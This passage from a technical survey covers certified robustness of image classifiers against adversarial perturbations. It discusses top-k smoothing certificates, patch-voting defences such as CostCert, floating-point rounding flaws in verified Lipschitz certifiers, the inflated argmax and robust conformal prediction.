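If highway and river have exactly equal probabilities, PREDICT abstains at least 99.9% of the time when α = 0.001, however many copies it uses. If the probabilities differ, enough copies will almost certainly separate them, but halving the difference requires about four times as many copies, and reducing it tenfold requires about a hundred times as many.

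PREDICT is stricter than a top-k set requires, because it also tests the order within the set. If 400 of 1,000 copies are classified as highway and 350 as river, the test gives a p-value of about 0.07, far above the 0.001 threshold. PREDICT therefore abstains even for k = 2, although both labels are well ahead of pasture, which has 150. To certify only the set, one could instead compute simultaneous confidence bounds for all four labels. Highway and river would each have at least 29% of the probability, and pasture and forest would each have at most about 20%, so the top-2 set would be certified even though the order of highway and river remains uncertain.

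An attacker can also sometimes deprive the user of an answer by making PREDICT abstain. The certificate guarantees that highway is in the ideal smoothed top-k set for every image within the radius. PREDICT only estimates that set, so it may abstain on an altered image if two labels are nearly tied. The attacker is unlikely, however, to make PREDICT return a list without highway.

### Results for smoothing

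Jia and colleagues tested their method on existing networks trained for single-label smoothing. The table gives the share of test images whose true label had a certified radius of at least 0.5, with σ = 0.5.

| Dataset | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 58.8% | 67.2% | |
| ImageNet | 46.6% | | 57.8% | 62.8% |

Going from one label to three adds 22 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on ImageNet. But CIFAR-10 has only ten labels, so a top-3 guarantee there excludes just seven, while a top-5 guarantee on ImageNet still excludes 995.

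The noise level involves a trade-off. Less noise gives higher accuracy on unaltered images, but certified accuracy then drops faster as the radius grows.

These old results compare well with recent deterministic ones. LipNeXt's 41.2% on ImageNet is for a single label at a radius of 36/255. Smoothing had already certified 46.6% at a radius about 3.5 times as large, though its certificates have a small probability of error and require far more computation per image.

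*RRISE* (2026) estimates that single-label smoothing with up to 100,000 copies per image needs more than 1,500 GPU-hours to certify 50,000 ImageNet images, or nearly two minutes per image. A top-k guarantee needs no further copies, since the same counts work for every k. To avoid most of the sampling, *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the smoothed probabilities and calibrates its predictions once to obtain radii that hold with high probability.

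The theorem works for any base classifier, but not all of them give a useful radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy falls sharply if the network has not been trained on noisy images, because its predictions fluctuate too much under noise.

### A few altered pixels

The ℓ₀ norm measures an attack by the number of pixels it alters, even if it changes those pixels completely. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adapts the top-k theorem to attacks that alter only a few pixels by hiding pixels instead of adding noise. The method keeps a small random selection of pixels, blanks out the rest and classifies the result. It repeats this many times and ranks the labels by how often they appear.

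If an image has d pixels, the program keeps e of them and the attacker alters r, then the probability that at least one altered pixel is visible is

h = 1 − C(d − r, e) / C(d, e),

where C(d, e) is the number of ways to choose e pixels from d. If no altered pixel is visible, the attack has no effect. The attacker can therefore raise or lower the probability of any label, or group of labels, by at most h. The named label stays in the top k if

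p − h > min over t = 1, …, k of (qₜ + h) / t.

The division by t has the same purpose as before. The certified radius is the largest number r of altered pixels that satisfies this condition.

The ImageNet experiments keep 1,000 pixels, so five altered pixels in a 224 by 224 image give h ≈ 0.096. Suppose this method also produces probabilities of 0.40 for highway, 0.35 for river and 0.15 for pasture. Highway is then certain to stay first if the attacker alters one pixel, and to stay in the top two if the attacker alters up to six.

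When up to five pixels are altered, the method certifies that the true label stays in the top three for 69.2% of ImageNet test images, and in first place for 60.8%. Converting the earlier ℓ₂ certificates gives only 9.0% for the top three, because they must cover the largest ℓ₂ change that five pixels can produce across three colour channels, which is √15, or about 3.9.

The certified radius is exactly tight for k = 1. For larger k, it may be one pixel too small, because the possible pixel selections are discrete and the proof can't always divide them in the exact proportions it needs.

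### Votes against a patch

A sticker on an object can alter far more than five pixels. Even a 32-by-32 patch covers 1,024 pixels, so a random selection of 1,000 pixels from the whole image would almost certainly include some of them. Voting defences make use of the fact that the altered pixels are all in one place.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on patch attacks, the program classifies 224 overlapping vertical strips, each 19 pixels wide, from every image. Each strip's classification counts as one vote for a label, and the program ranks the labels by votes. A patch m pixels wide touches at most m + 18 strips. The attacker may control all the votes from those strips but none of the others.

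PatchGuard, a voting defence from 2021, compares the true label with each rival separately. For each possible patch position, it gives the rival every vote the attacker might control and counts how many rivals could catch up with the true label. If fewer than k could, the true label stays in the top k.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this method's weakness with a picture of a panda. The picture has 17 votes, and a patch can control three of them. Votes that the patch cannot affect are called clean. The table shows the case where the patch covers three pieces that had voted for panda.

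| Label | Original votes | Clean votes | Most votes after the attack | Extra votes needed to tie with panda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 9 | 6 | | |
| Dog | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Cat | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

Either dog or cat could reach 7 votes and overtake panda, but they can't both do so, because the attacker's patch controls only three votes. The pairwise method counts each of those votes twice, once for dog and once for cat, so it allows for both labels overtaking panda at once. With 1,000 labels, it in effect counts each vote the patch controls 999 times.

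Checking every way of distributing the votes would avoid this, but with 50 controlled votes and 999 rivals there are about 10⁸⁶ ways. CostCert, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, calculates how many votes the cheapest successful attack would need. For each position of the patch, it works as follows:

1. Count the clean votes for every label.
2. Count the rivals that already have at least as many clean votes as the true label. Call this number a. If a is k or more, certification fails.
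3. Otherwise, the attacker needs k − a more rivals to catch up. The cheapest choices are those with the most clean votes among the remaining rivals.
4. Add up the extra votes that these rivals need to tie with the true label. This total is the smallest tie cost.

The true label stays in the top k if, for every position of the patch, the attacker controls fewer votes than it needs for k other labels to catch up with the true label. For k = 2, both dog and cat would have to catch up with panda, which takes 2 + 2 = 4 votes. The attacker controls three, so panda stays in the top two for this position. For k = 1, the attacker needs only two votes, so panda may lose first place.

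This resembles the division by t in the smoothing theorem, because in both cases k rival labels must catch up at the same time while sharing a limited supply of votes or probability.

CostCert has no sampling error because it classifies every strip. Votes are whole numbers, so it can also compare the tie cost with the attacker's votes exactly. It counts a tie against the true label, so the certificate does not depend on how the classifier breaks ties.

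### CostCert and PatchGuard compared

Zhou and colleagues tested both methods with the same type of network, a vision transformer. They wrote their own version of PatchGuard's top-k analysis because the original code is not public. The results below are for ImageNet and a square patch covering 3% of the image.

| k | CostCert, certified | PatchGuard, certified | CostCert, no attack | PatchGuard, no attack |
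|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0% | 40.0% | 70.3% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 49.5% | 48.7% | 80.2% | 77.8% |
| 3 | 56.5% | 53.3% | 84.2% | 81.3% |
| 5 | 64.0% | 58.3% | 87.7% | 84.4% |

PatchGuard certifies more images than CostCert for k = 1 because it also discards some suspicious votes, which somewhat lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Without this step, the two methods certify exactly the same number of images for k = 1. In that case the attacker needs only one rival label to catch up and can give that label every vote under their control, so the pairwise method counts no vote twice. CostCert's advantage appears at k = 2 and grows with k.

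CostCert's advantage over PatchGuard grows with the size of the patch. With patches 96 pixels wide, CostCert still certifies between 29.9% and 57.3% of images across three datasets and k values of 5 and 10, while PatchGuard certifies none.

When all 224 strips of an image vote for the true label, a patch 96 pixels wide can control 114 of the votes, leaving 110 clean ones. PatchGuard compares the true label with one rival at a time. Any of the other 999 labels could get 114 votes, so PatchGuard can guarantee only that the true label is among all 1,000 labels. But for two rivals to both match the true label, they would need 220 votes in total, more than the patch controls, so CostCert certifies the true label in the top two. The ImageNet test had 2,365 such images.

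These votes can certify that the label is in the top 2, but no method that relies only on them could certify that it comes first, because the attacker controls more than half. The top-2 guarantee is still weak, because the attacker may be able to put any of the other 999 labels first.

For less clear-cut images, the certified list can become long. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, CostCert certifies a marmot in first place against a patch 16 pixels wide, in the top 4 at 48 pixels and in the top 11 at 80. PatchGuard's certified list contains 7 labels at 48 pixels and all 1,000 at 80.

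Once the votes are available, CostCert analyses all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in 1,048 seconds, or about 0.02 seconds each. Obtaining the votes takes 224 runs of the network per image, compared with 100,000 for smoothing. The experiments cover only a single square patch. They also leave out defences that mask parts of the image and check whether the results agree. Such defences do better for a single label but don't extend easily to top-k claims.

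### Images with several true labels

A satellite image may show both a highway and a river, so both labels are correct. MultiGuard, a 2022 defence based on Gaussian smoothing, guarantees that a minimum number of an image's true labels stay in the predicted set under any perturbation within a given ℓ₂ radius. If that minimum is one, the set might lose either highway or river. Zhou and colleagues suggest a stricter guarantee against patch attacks, in which CostCert checks each true label and certifies the image only if all of them stay in the top k. They have not yet tested this extension.

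## Does the certificate hold for the floating-point program?

Deterministic certificates usually describe a network that computes with exact real numbers. The actual program stores each value in a fixed number of bits and rounds almost every product and sum to fit. A certificate can therefore be correct for the exact network even though the program returns a different label for some input in the ball.

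Undecidability is no longer an obstacle for the floating-point program, because every finite floating-point score is a rational number and a computer can compare two of them in one step, even if they are equal. The ball also contains only finitely many floating-point inputs, so a program could in principle test them all. But the results would apply to the function the program computes, which differs slightly from the one in the proof.

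### How rounding creates ties and reverses orders

The common formats float16, float32 and float64 keep 11, 24 and 53 binary digits of a number. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring numbers are about 0.004 apart in float16 and about 0.0000005 apart in float32. Suppose the exact scores are 4.101 for highway and 4.100 for river. In float16, both round to 4.1015625. If river comes first in the list, the program prints river, although highway has the higher exact score.

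Such ties may not be rare. Float16 has only 1,024 numbers from 4 up to 8, so a classifier with 1,000 labels can easily give two labels the same score.

Rounding two numbers once can make them equal but can't reverse their order, while a longer calculation that rounds at each step can. Suppose highway's score is the sum 2048 + 1 + 1 − 2046, which is 4, and river's score is 3. Between 2048 and 4096, float16 can represent only even numbers, and it rounds 2049 down to 2048. Adding from left to right, the program loses both 1s and gives highway a score of 2, which is below river's. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets the correct 4. Two machines that add in different orders can therefore rank the labels differently with the same weights.

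### Errors in an earlier certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray's *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) identifies three ways in which the software for Leino and colleagues' Lipschitz certificate could certify labels that an attacker can change.

One mistake was in computing the Lipschitz bounds. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added a small constant to the length of a vector, which made the bounds too low for layers with small weights. The team prepared a network for which the software reported that 98.42% of 10,000 handwritten digits were both correctly labelled and certified at an ℓ₂ radius of 1.58. They then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified digits.

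The program also mishandled ties. It should have compared the winner with every other label, but it left out every label whose score equalled the highest. If all the scores were equal, it had no labels left to compare and certified the output at any radius. Likewise, if highway and river both scored 4 and pasture scored 1, the program would never compare highway with river. Leino and Fredrikson's definition of a top-k set has the same weakness when labels tie for first place.

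The third problem came from rounding itself. For extremely small weights, the computed Lipschitz bounds were 0, so every output passed.

### Why power iteration can underestimate

Even without these mistakes, the software's bounds could be too low, because the power method approaches the largest stretch of a weight matrix M from below. It starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces v with MᵀMv, and returns ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. This ratio is how much M stretches one vector, so it can't exceed the largest stretch.

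Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the same number from above. It replaces the matrix M with MᵀM n times and then computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This norm is never smaller than the largest stretch. Each replacement squares the largest stretch, so taking the square root of the norm n times gives an upper bound on the original matrix's largest stretch.

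For example, suppose M stretches one direction by 3 and the perpendicular direction by 2, and the power method starts with a vector halfway between them.

| Steps | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 3.01 |

The true value is 3. If the estimate is 2.97 for each of eight such layers, the product of the factors is almost 8% too low. If the power method started exactly in the direction that M stretches by 2, it would return 2 at every step.

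### A certifier verified in Dafny

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a specification. They proved that if the program certifies an output for a radius e, then every input within e of the original gets the same argmax. The specification breaks ties by choosing the lowest index. The program requires the winner's lead to strictly exceed e times the Lipschitz bound, so it rejects any tie for first place, even at radius 0, where the label can't change.

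The certifier itself avoids floating-point errors by calculating with arbitrary-precision rational numbers. To limit the length of these numbers, it truncates matrix entries to 16 decimal places during Gram iteration and adds a bound on the resulting error. It also computes square roots with a method that never underestimates them.

The proof takes some mathematics as given, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts about norms that make Gram iteration work. It covers only fully connected ReLU networks without constant terms. It also assumes that the network, unlike the certifier, runs in exact real arithmetic.

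| Dataset | ℓ₂ radius | Time to compute the bounds | Certified | Certified by the unverified software | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.74% | 95.76% | 95.40% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | about 20 minutes | 83.65% | 83.70% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 19 hours | 46.12% | 46.42% | 35.95% |

The verified bounds certify at most 0.3 percentage points fewer images than the unverified ones, so they are nearly as tight. Their main drawback is the time needed to compute them, but this is done only once per network. Certifying an output afterwards takes about 8 milliseconds.

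### Counterexamples to the verified certifier

Murray then tested whether the remaining assumption matters. The global Lipschitz bound usually exaggerates how fast the scores change, but this slack does not always absorb the rounding. The search started from a test image, moved to the decision boundary and looked for two nearby inputs that the program labelled differently, even though the verified certifier certified one at a radius that included the other. Murray found 30 such pairs for each of the three networks in each of float16, float32 and float64, and confirmed them in exact rational arithmetic.

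The slack doesn't help because it shrinks with the radius. If the bound allows a change of 5 per unit of distance and the true rate is 3, the slack is (5 − 3) × 0.1 = 0.2 at a radius of 0.1, but only 0.000002 at a radius of 0.000001. Rounding errors don't shrink with the radius, so they exceed the slack at points close enough to the boundary.

The radii were far too small to matter for recognizing images in float32, but some were large enough in float16, which has much larger rounding errors. Murray also built three variants of the networks whose very large constants cancel in exact arithmetic but cause large rounding errors even in float32. At the ordinary radii in the table, the search refuted the certificates of 24, 204 and 370 test images for these variants.

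### Adding an allowance for rounding

Murray's remedy is to bound how far the program can stray from the exact network. Each layer can stretch the error it receives from the layer before, and it adds new error roughly in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. Following these two effects through the layers gives a bound E on the error in the lead of one label over another. The certifier then requires, for every rival,

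computed lead at the centre − Lε − E_centre − E_ball > 0,

where L is the Lipschitz bound for the exact lead, E_centre is the error bound at the original image and E_ball is the error bound for all inputs in the ball.

The condition accounts for rounding error twice because the Lipschitz bound applies only to the exact network. The computed scores change in small jumps, so their rate of change between neighbouring inputs has no useful limit. Subtracting E_centre from the computed lead at the centre gives a lower bound on the exact lead there. Subtracting Lε extends this bound to the exact lead at any other input in the ball, and subtracting E_ball then gives a lower bound on the lead the program computes at that input.

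The theorem requires that no calculation overflow, meaning exceed the largest number in the format, for any input in the ball. A separate check establishes this layer by layer. The weights and inputs must also be numbers in the program's format, and the activation functions must not round. ReLU does not round because it only compares its input with 0, but sigmoid and tanh do.

The method fails in float16 because the error bound is too large to be useful. The rounding error in a sum of n products can be up to (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the combined size of the products, where u is 2⁻¹¹ for float16 and 2⁻²⁴ for float32. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, this factor is about 0.0002 in float32 and 3.5 in float16. Murray's certifier certified no test images in float16, the format in which the counterexamples are most worrying.

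The next table gives the share of test images that were correctly labelled and certified in float32. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters, here with 62 or 47 labels. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in float64 and used measurements from that run to tighten the error bounds. This takes longer but is practical before a network goes into use.

| Dataset | Ignoring rounding | With the allowance | With the allowance and measurements |
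|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 62 labels | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 labels | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The rounding allowance grows with the length of the image vector, and the attacker allowance grows with the radius. The ratio of length to radius is about 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for the 62 characters. On CIFAR-10, the average rounding allowance was slightly larger than the average attacker allowance. The size of the network does not explain the loss on CIFAR-10, because the network for the characters has the same hidden layers.

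In float64, Murray's certifier certified exactly the same images with and without the allowance. A user who can run the network in float64 can therefore avoid the loss. Murray also sped up the computation of the Lipschitz bounds by running Gram iteration in float64 and tracking its rounding error, which cut the time for the CIFAR-10 bounds from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds.

### Machine-checked proofs

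Murray formalized the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The checking matters because language models helped write both the proofs and the certifier. But the certifier is a Python program without a machine-checked proof.

The Rocq proofs assume sixteen axioms, of which ten concern the largest stretch of a matrix and six come from Rocq's standard library. One of the library's axioms, sig_forall_dec, is a form of the limited principle of omniscience (LPO), so a constructive mathematician would not accept the proof as it stands. But the certifier doesn't need LPO, because its final test compares two rational numbers.

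*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) also uses Rocq. It formalizes several ways of turning a logical property, such as robustness, into a penalty that training can reduce. In one of them, DL2, the penalty for violating a ≤ b is the amount by which a exceeds b. If the property is that river scores no higher than highway, the penalty is already 0 at a tie, so minimizing it need not produce a margin. The paper proves properties of the translation over the real numbers, so its proofs do not cover rounding in the trained network.

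### Outward rounding

Interval arithmetic, which Zhou and colleagues use to bound Lipschitz constants, is another way to protect a certifier's own calculations from rounding error. It rounds outwards, so with three decimal places, one third becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. Doubling that gives the interval from 0.666 to 0.668, which still contains two thirds. More digits make the intervals narrower.

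Because their method is slow, Zhou and colleagues see it mainly as a reference for checking faster ones. They point out that a theoretically sound method can still give inaccurate bounds if its code uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

Outward rounding and the rational arithmetic used by Tobler and colleagues both protect the certifier's calculation against rounding error. The resulting Lipschitz bound still describes the network as computed in exact arithmetic, so a claim about the deployed program needs a further allowance, like Murray's, for that program's own rounding error.

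A verifier can also add the program's rounding errors to its intervals at every step, but these additions can build up quickly. Murray tested a version of one such verifier, GPUPoly, that deliberately undercounted float32 rounding. On CIFAR-10, its share of correct and certified images fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though it covered a smaller set of changes than Murray's certifier.

### The allowance for a top-k set

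Murray's theorem covers a single winning label, but the same argument works for sets. The following derivation does not come from a published source.

Let sᵢ(x′) be the exact score of label i at x′, and ŝᵢ(x′) the score that the program computes. Suppose that these differ by at most r for every label, at the centre x and at every other floating-point input in the ball. As before, let c be the most that the difference between two exact scores can change within the ball. Then for any label j in the top-k set at the centre and any label i outside it,

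ŝⱼ(x′) − ŝᵢ(x′) ≥ sⱼ(x′) − sᵢ(x′) − 2r
≥ sⱼ(x) − sᵢ(x) − c − 2r
≥ ŝⱼ(x) − ŝᵢ(x) − c − 4r.

The program's top-k set is therefore constant if the computed gap between places k and k + 1 is greater than c + 4r. A smaller allowance is enough for claims about the exact network.

| Claim | Where r must hold, for all labels | Computed gap must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| The exact network has the same top-k set as the program at x | At x | 2r |
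| The exact network's top-k set is constant over the ball | At x | c + 2r |
| The program's top-k set is constant over the ball | At every floating-point input in the ball, including x | c + 4r |

An allowance of 2r is not enough for the last claim. In this example, c is 0.6 and r is 0.05.

| | Label in the set | Label outside | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed at the centre | 2.00 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
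| Exact at the centre | 1.95 | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| Exact at x′ | 1.65 | 1.60 | 0.05 |
| Computed at x′ | 1.60 | 1.65 | −0.05 |

The outside label overtakes at x′ even though the computed gap of 0.75 exceeds c + 2r, which is 0.7. The gap does not exceed c + 4r, which is 0.8. If the certifier computes the scores at the centre exactly, there is no rounding error there, and a gap above c + 2r is enough.

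The same correction applies to the other claims. In the earlier conditions for a unique winner, label retention and winner containment, c becomes c + 4r. For relaxed top-K robustness, Kc becomes K(c + 4r). The certifier must also evaluate the condition in rational arithmetic or with outward rounding. Otherwise, its own rounding errors need another allowance.

For the satellite image, the top-2 gap is 2.9 and c is 0.6, so the certificate holds for any r below 0.575. Certifying highway as the unique winner would allow much less rounding error, because it leads river by only 0.2. Even if better bounds reduced c to 0.19, r would have to be below 0.0025, and a single rounding of a score near 4 to float16 can cause an error of almost 0.002. Rounding may also swap highway and river within the certified set, but this doesn't affect the top-2 claim.

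One can often improve on 4r by bounding the error in each score difference directly, as Murray does. Errors from the earlier layers affect both scores and partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The errors from computing the two scores in the final layer need not cancel. For a top-k set, the certifier would apply Murray's condition to every pair made up of one label inside the set and one outside it.

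The value of r depends on how the program runs. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces extremely small float32 and float64 results with zero and has no supported way to turn this off. Slightly larger error bounds cover this case, although the Rocq proof doesn't include them. The theory doesn't cover specialized hardware or combined operations that round differently.

Voting defences avoid the problem of rounding error if the program always gives the same label to the same strip of an image, because a patch then can't change the votes of strips it doesn't touch. Randomized smoothing doesn't avoid it entirely, because its theorem assumes exactly Gaussian noise and a computer can only add rounded noise.

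## When is a certified set good enough?

Suppose a certifier returns {highway, river} for a satellite image that an attacker may have altered by at most ε. The unaltered image lies within ε of the received one, so the certificate covers it too. The network's top label for the unaltered image is therefore highway or river, but the attacker may have chosen which of the two ranks first for the received image.

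This reasoning holds only if distances are the same in both directions. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that some attacks on text don't meet this condition. If an attacker can insert words, the certifier has to consider every text that can be made by deleting words from the one it received.

The set {highway, river} is good enough if the user can take an action that is acceptable for both labels. It is more useful than ⊥ only if that action would be unacceptable for at least one other label in the list.

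### Three uses of a set

A survey of farmland needs to know only whether each patch of ground counts as farmland.

| Label | Action |
|---|---|
| Highway | Leave out |
| River | Leave out |
| Pasture | Count |
| Forest | Leave out |

If the certified set is {highway, river}, the survey leaves the patch out whichever label comes first, so an attacker who swaps the two labels does not affect the survey. If the certifier had returned ⊥, someone would have had to look at the image.

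In other cases, the labels require different actions, but a second test can choose between them. *Relaxing Local Robustness* gives the example of a leopard mistaken for a jaguar. If a wildlife camera's certified set is {leopard, jaguar}, the camera's location shows which animal it is, because wild jaguars live in the Americas and wild leopards live in Africa and Asia. An attacker who can alter only the pixels can't affect this test. A second neural network that reads the same pixels would need its own certificate.

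A person can also make the choice. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) cites evidence that people decide faster and more accurately when they see prediction sets. That evidence concerns conformal prediction sets, described below, so it supports certified top-k sets only indirectly.

The set {highway, river} is much less useful to someone planning a route for a lorry.

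| Action | If the image shows a highway | If the image shows a river |
|---|---|---|
| Mark as drivable | The lorry arrives on time | The lorry drives into a river |
| Mark as blocked | The lorry makes a detour | The lorry avoids the river |
| Send someone to look | The lorry arrives a day late | The lorry avoids the river |

If the planner uses only the top label, an attacker may be able to change that label from river to highway without leaving the certified set. If the planner uses the whole set, only the last two actions are acceptable, and both would also have been acceptable with ⊥, so the set has not helped to find a drivable road. A certifier with permitted label groups could disallow sets that contain both highway and river, but it would then return ⊥ for this image.

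### Abstaining instead

A classifier that returns one certified label or ⊥ is easier to use than one that returns a certified set, because each label can have its own action, but it answers less often. In an ImageNet experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, randomized smoothing certified a single label for 70.06% of images at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.14 and abstained on the rest. Each image required 2,000 runs of the network.

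Another test needs less computation. It approves a label if a score from one noisy copy of the image exceeds a threshold, which is set using unlabelled images from the same source as the future ones. The test approved 56.11% of images with one run each, not counting the 50 runs used to choose the label. Its guarantee is weaker because it doesn't apply to any particular image. It ensures only that, on average, at most 5% of future images are approved even though an attack has changed their label.

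An attacker may also try to cause abstention. With a Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs, the certifier needs a gap of more than c after place k to return the set, where c is again the most an attack can change a gap. If the gap exceeds 2c on the unaltered image, it still exceeds c after the attack, so the certifier still returns the set. In the satellite example, the gap after second place is 2.9 and 2c is 1.2, so no attack of the permitted size can make the certifier abstain on the top two.

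### The inflated argmax

A classifier's label can also change when its training data changes. In *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, Soloff, Barber and Willett (2025) propose a rule that returns several labels when the scores are close. They apply it to estimated probabilities, but it works for any list of scores.

For a chosen ε, which here measures a change in the scores and not in the image, let Rⱼ be all lists of scores in which label j leads every other label by at least ε/√2. The inflated argmax of a list w is

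{ j : the Euclidean distance from w to Rⱼ is less than ε }.

The set includes a label if a small change to the scores would make that label a clear winner. It always contains every label with the highest score.

With two labels, suppose highway leads river by g. The smallest change that makes river lead by ε/√2 lowers highway's score and raises river's by the same amount. The two changes must add up to g + ε/√2, so the distance is (g + ε/√2)/√2. This is less than ε exactly when g < ε/√2. With ε = 0.1, the rule returns both labels if the lead is below about 0.071, and otherwise only the leader.

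| Highway | River | Ordinary argmax | Inflated argmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.46 | highway | highway |
| 0.505 | 0.495 | highway | highway, river |
| 0.495 | 0.505 | river | highway, river |
| 0.46 | 0.54 | river | river |

Soloff and colleagues prove that, for any number of labels, two lists of scores less than ε apart give sets that share at least one label. The scores must therefore move by at least ε for the set to change from {highway} to {river}.

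A simpler rule that includes every label within ε/√2 of the highest score also guarantees an overlap, but it can return larger sets. If highway and river tie for first, the simpler rule includes pasture when it is less than 0.71ε behind. The inflated argmax includes pasture only when it is less than about 0.52ε behind, because pasture would have to overtake both leaders at once.

Soloff and colleagues combine the rule with bagging, which means training many networks on random parts of the data and averaging their probabilities. They then ask how often removing one training example produces a set with no label in common with the original. If each network uses half of the n examples and there are L labels, this happens for at most a fraction

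δ = (1 − 1/L) / (ε²(n − 1))

of the examples. With 60,000 training images, ten labels and ε = 0.05, δ is about 0.006, or 360 images. The formula assumes an average over every possible half of the data, which any real program can only approximate.

The Fashion MNIST experiment used 1,000 networks and tested the removal of 500 training images, one at a time. The last column is for the test image with the most disjoint sets.

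| Method | Correct label returned alone | Average set size | Removals giving a disjoint set, worst test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, argmax | 87.9% | 1 | 100% |
| One network, inflated argmax | 87.3% | 1.015 | 100% |
| Bagging, argmax | 89.3% | 1 | 96.6% |
| Bagging, inflated argmax | 88.6% | 1.018 | 0% |

Only the combination eliminated disjoint sets, and it rarely returned more than one label.

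This result concerns changes in the training data, with the test image held fixed. The overlap theorem can also apply to an altered image if a certifier proves that the scores move by less than ε throughout the perturbation ball. But overlap is a weak guarantee. Suppose an attack moves the scores from the second row of the first table to the last, a distance of about 0.064, which is less than ε. The two sets share river, but the attacked image's set omits highway, the original winner. For two labels, always keeping the original winner would require a threshold of √2·ε, which is twice as large.

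### Robust conformal prediction

None of the methods described so far guarantees that the true label is in the set. Conformal prediction guarantees this with a chosen probability, using a separate calibration set of labelled images. It gives each calibration image a score for how badly the true label fits the network's output. With 99 calibration images and a target of 90%, it takes the 90th smallest score as a threshold q. For a new image, it scores every possible label in the same way and returns those with scores of at most q.

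This works if the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images. The misfit of its true label is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 numbers, ties aside, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at most q.

This argument fails under attack because the altered image can no longer be treated as a random draw from that source. Robust conformal prediction allows for the largest change an attack could cause. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses a Lipschitz bound to limit how far an attack can change each label's misfit. If the limit is 0.10 and q is 0.70, the prediction set includes every label with a misfit of up to 0.80.

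| Label | Misfit | Ordinary set | Robust set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.30 | yes | yes |
| River | 0.35 | yes | yes |
| Pasture | 0.78 | no | yes |
| Forest | 0.85 | no | no |

If the true label's misfit was at most 0.70 before the attack, it is at most 0.80 afterwards, so the label stays in the robust set.

On ImageNet, with a coverage target of 90% and an ℓ₂ radius of 0.02, Massena and colleagues obtained sets averaging 111 labels. The sets contained the true label for 97.4% of test images, so they were larger than the target required. CAS, an earlier method based on randomized smoothing, returned all 1,000 labels for every image. The methods used different networks, and CAS had only 1,024 noisy copies per image, so the comparison is not entirely even. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that CAS sets grow considerably with fewer than 2,000 copies. A set of 111 labels is far too large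 for most decisions, and the radius is only a seventh of the 0.141 used in many tests of single-label certificates.

Newer methods need fewer noisy copies. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski count how often a label's score passes a threshold instead of averaging the scores, and obtain small sets on CIFAR-10 with about 150 copies. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one copy, but the noise must be new each time because an attacker can defeat fixed noise.

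The 90% is an average over images. If half the images show highways and half show rivers, a method that covers 99% of the highways and 81% of the rivers meets the target. The guarantee also doesn't limit the size of the sets. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack designed to enlarge the sets until they are uninformative.

### Protecting only against costly errors

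The lorry planner mainly wants to avoid mistaking a river for a highway. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the user list the cost of each kind of mistake in a matrix, then certify that no attack within a given radius can cause a mistake with a positive cost.

Their certificate uses the smoothing formula for k = 1, but replaces the strongest rival's probability with that of the most likely label the user wants to avoid. In the earlier smoothing example, river was highway's strongest rival and the radius was 0.033. If the image shows a highway and pasture is the only label to avoid in the farmland survey, the radius rises to 0.196. Pasture never wins within that radius, so the certificate gives winner containment for the other three labels.

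Which labels would be serious mistakes depends on the true label, which the user doesn't know for a new image. The survey avoids this problem by excluding pasture for every image, but it then gets no certificate for images of real pastures.

Xin and colleagues also train networks to increase these radii. The table gives the share of relevant CIFAR-10 test images for which they certified that no costly mistake was possible within an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5. "Reweighted training" means ordinary methods adjusted to give more weight to the labels at risk.

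| Costly mistakes | Best standard training | Best reweighted training | Their training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label taken for any other | 27.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Several labels taken for any other | 30.2% | 43.3% | 46.8% |
| One label taken for one particular other | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| One label taken for several particular others | 45.2% | 75.3% | 80.4% |

Overall accuracy stayed at about 67%, slightly above most of the standard methods. In the first two rows, every mistake with these labels counts as harmful, so the certificate is no easier to obtain than the usual one and the improvement comes from training. Reweighting already provides most of that improvement.

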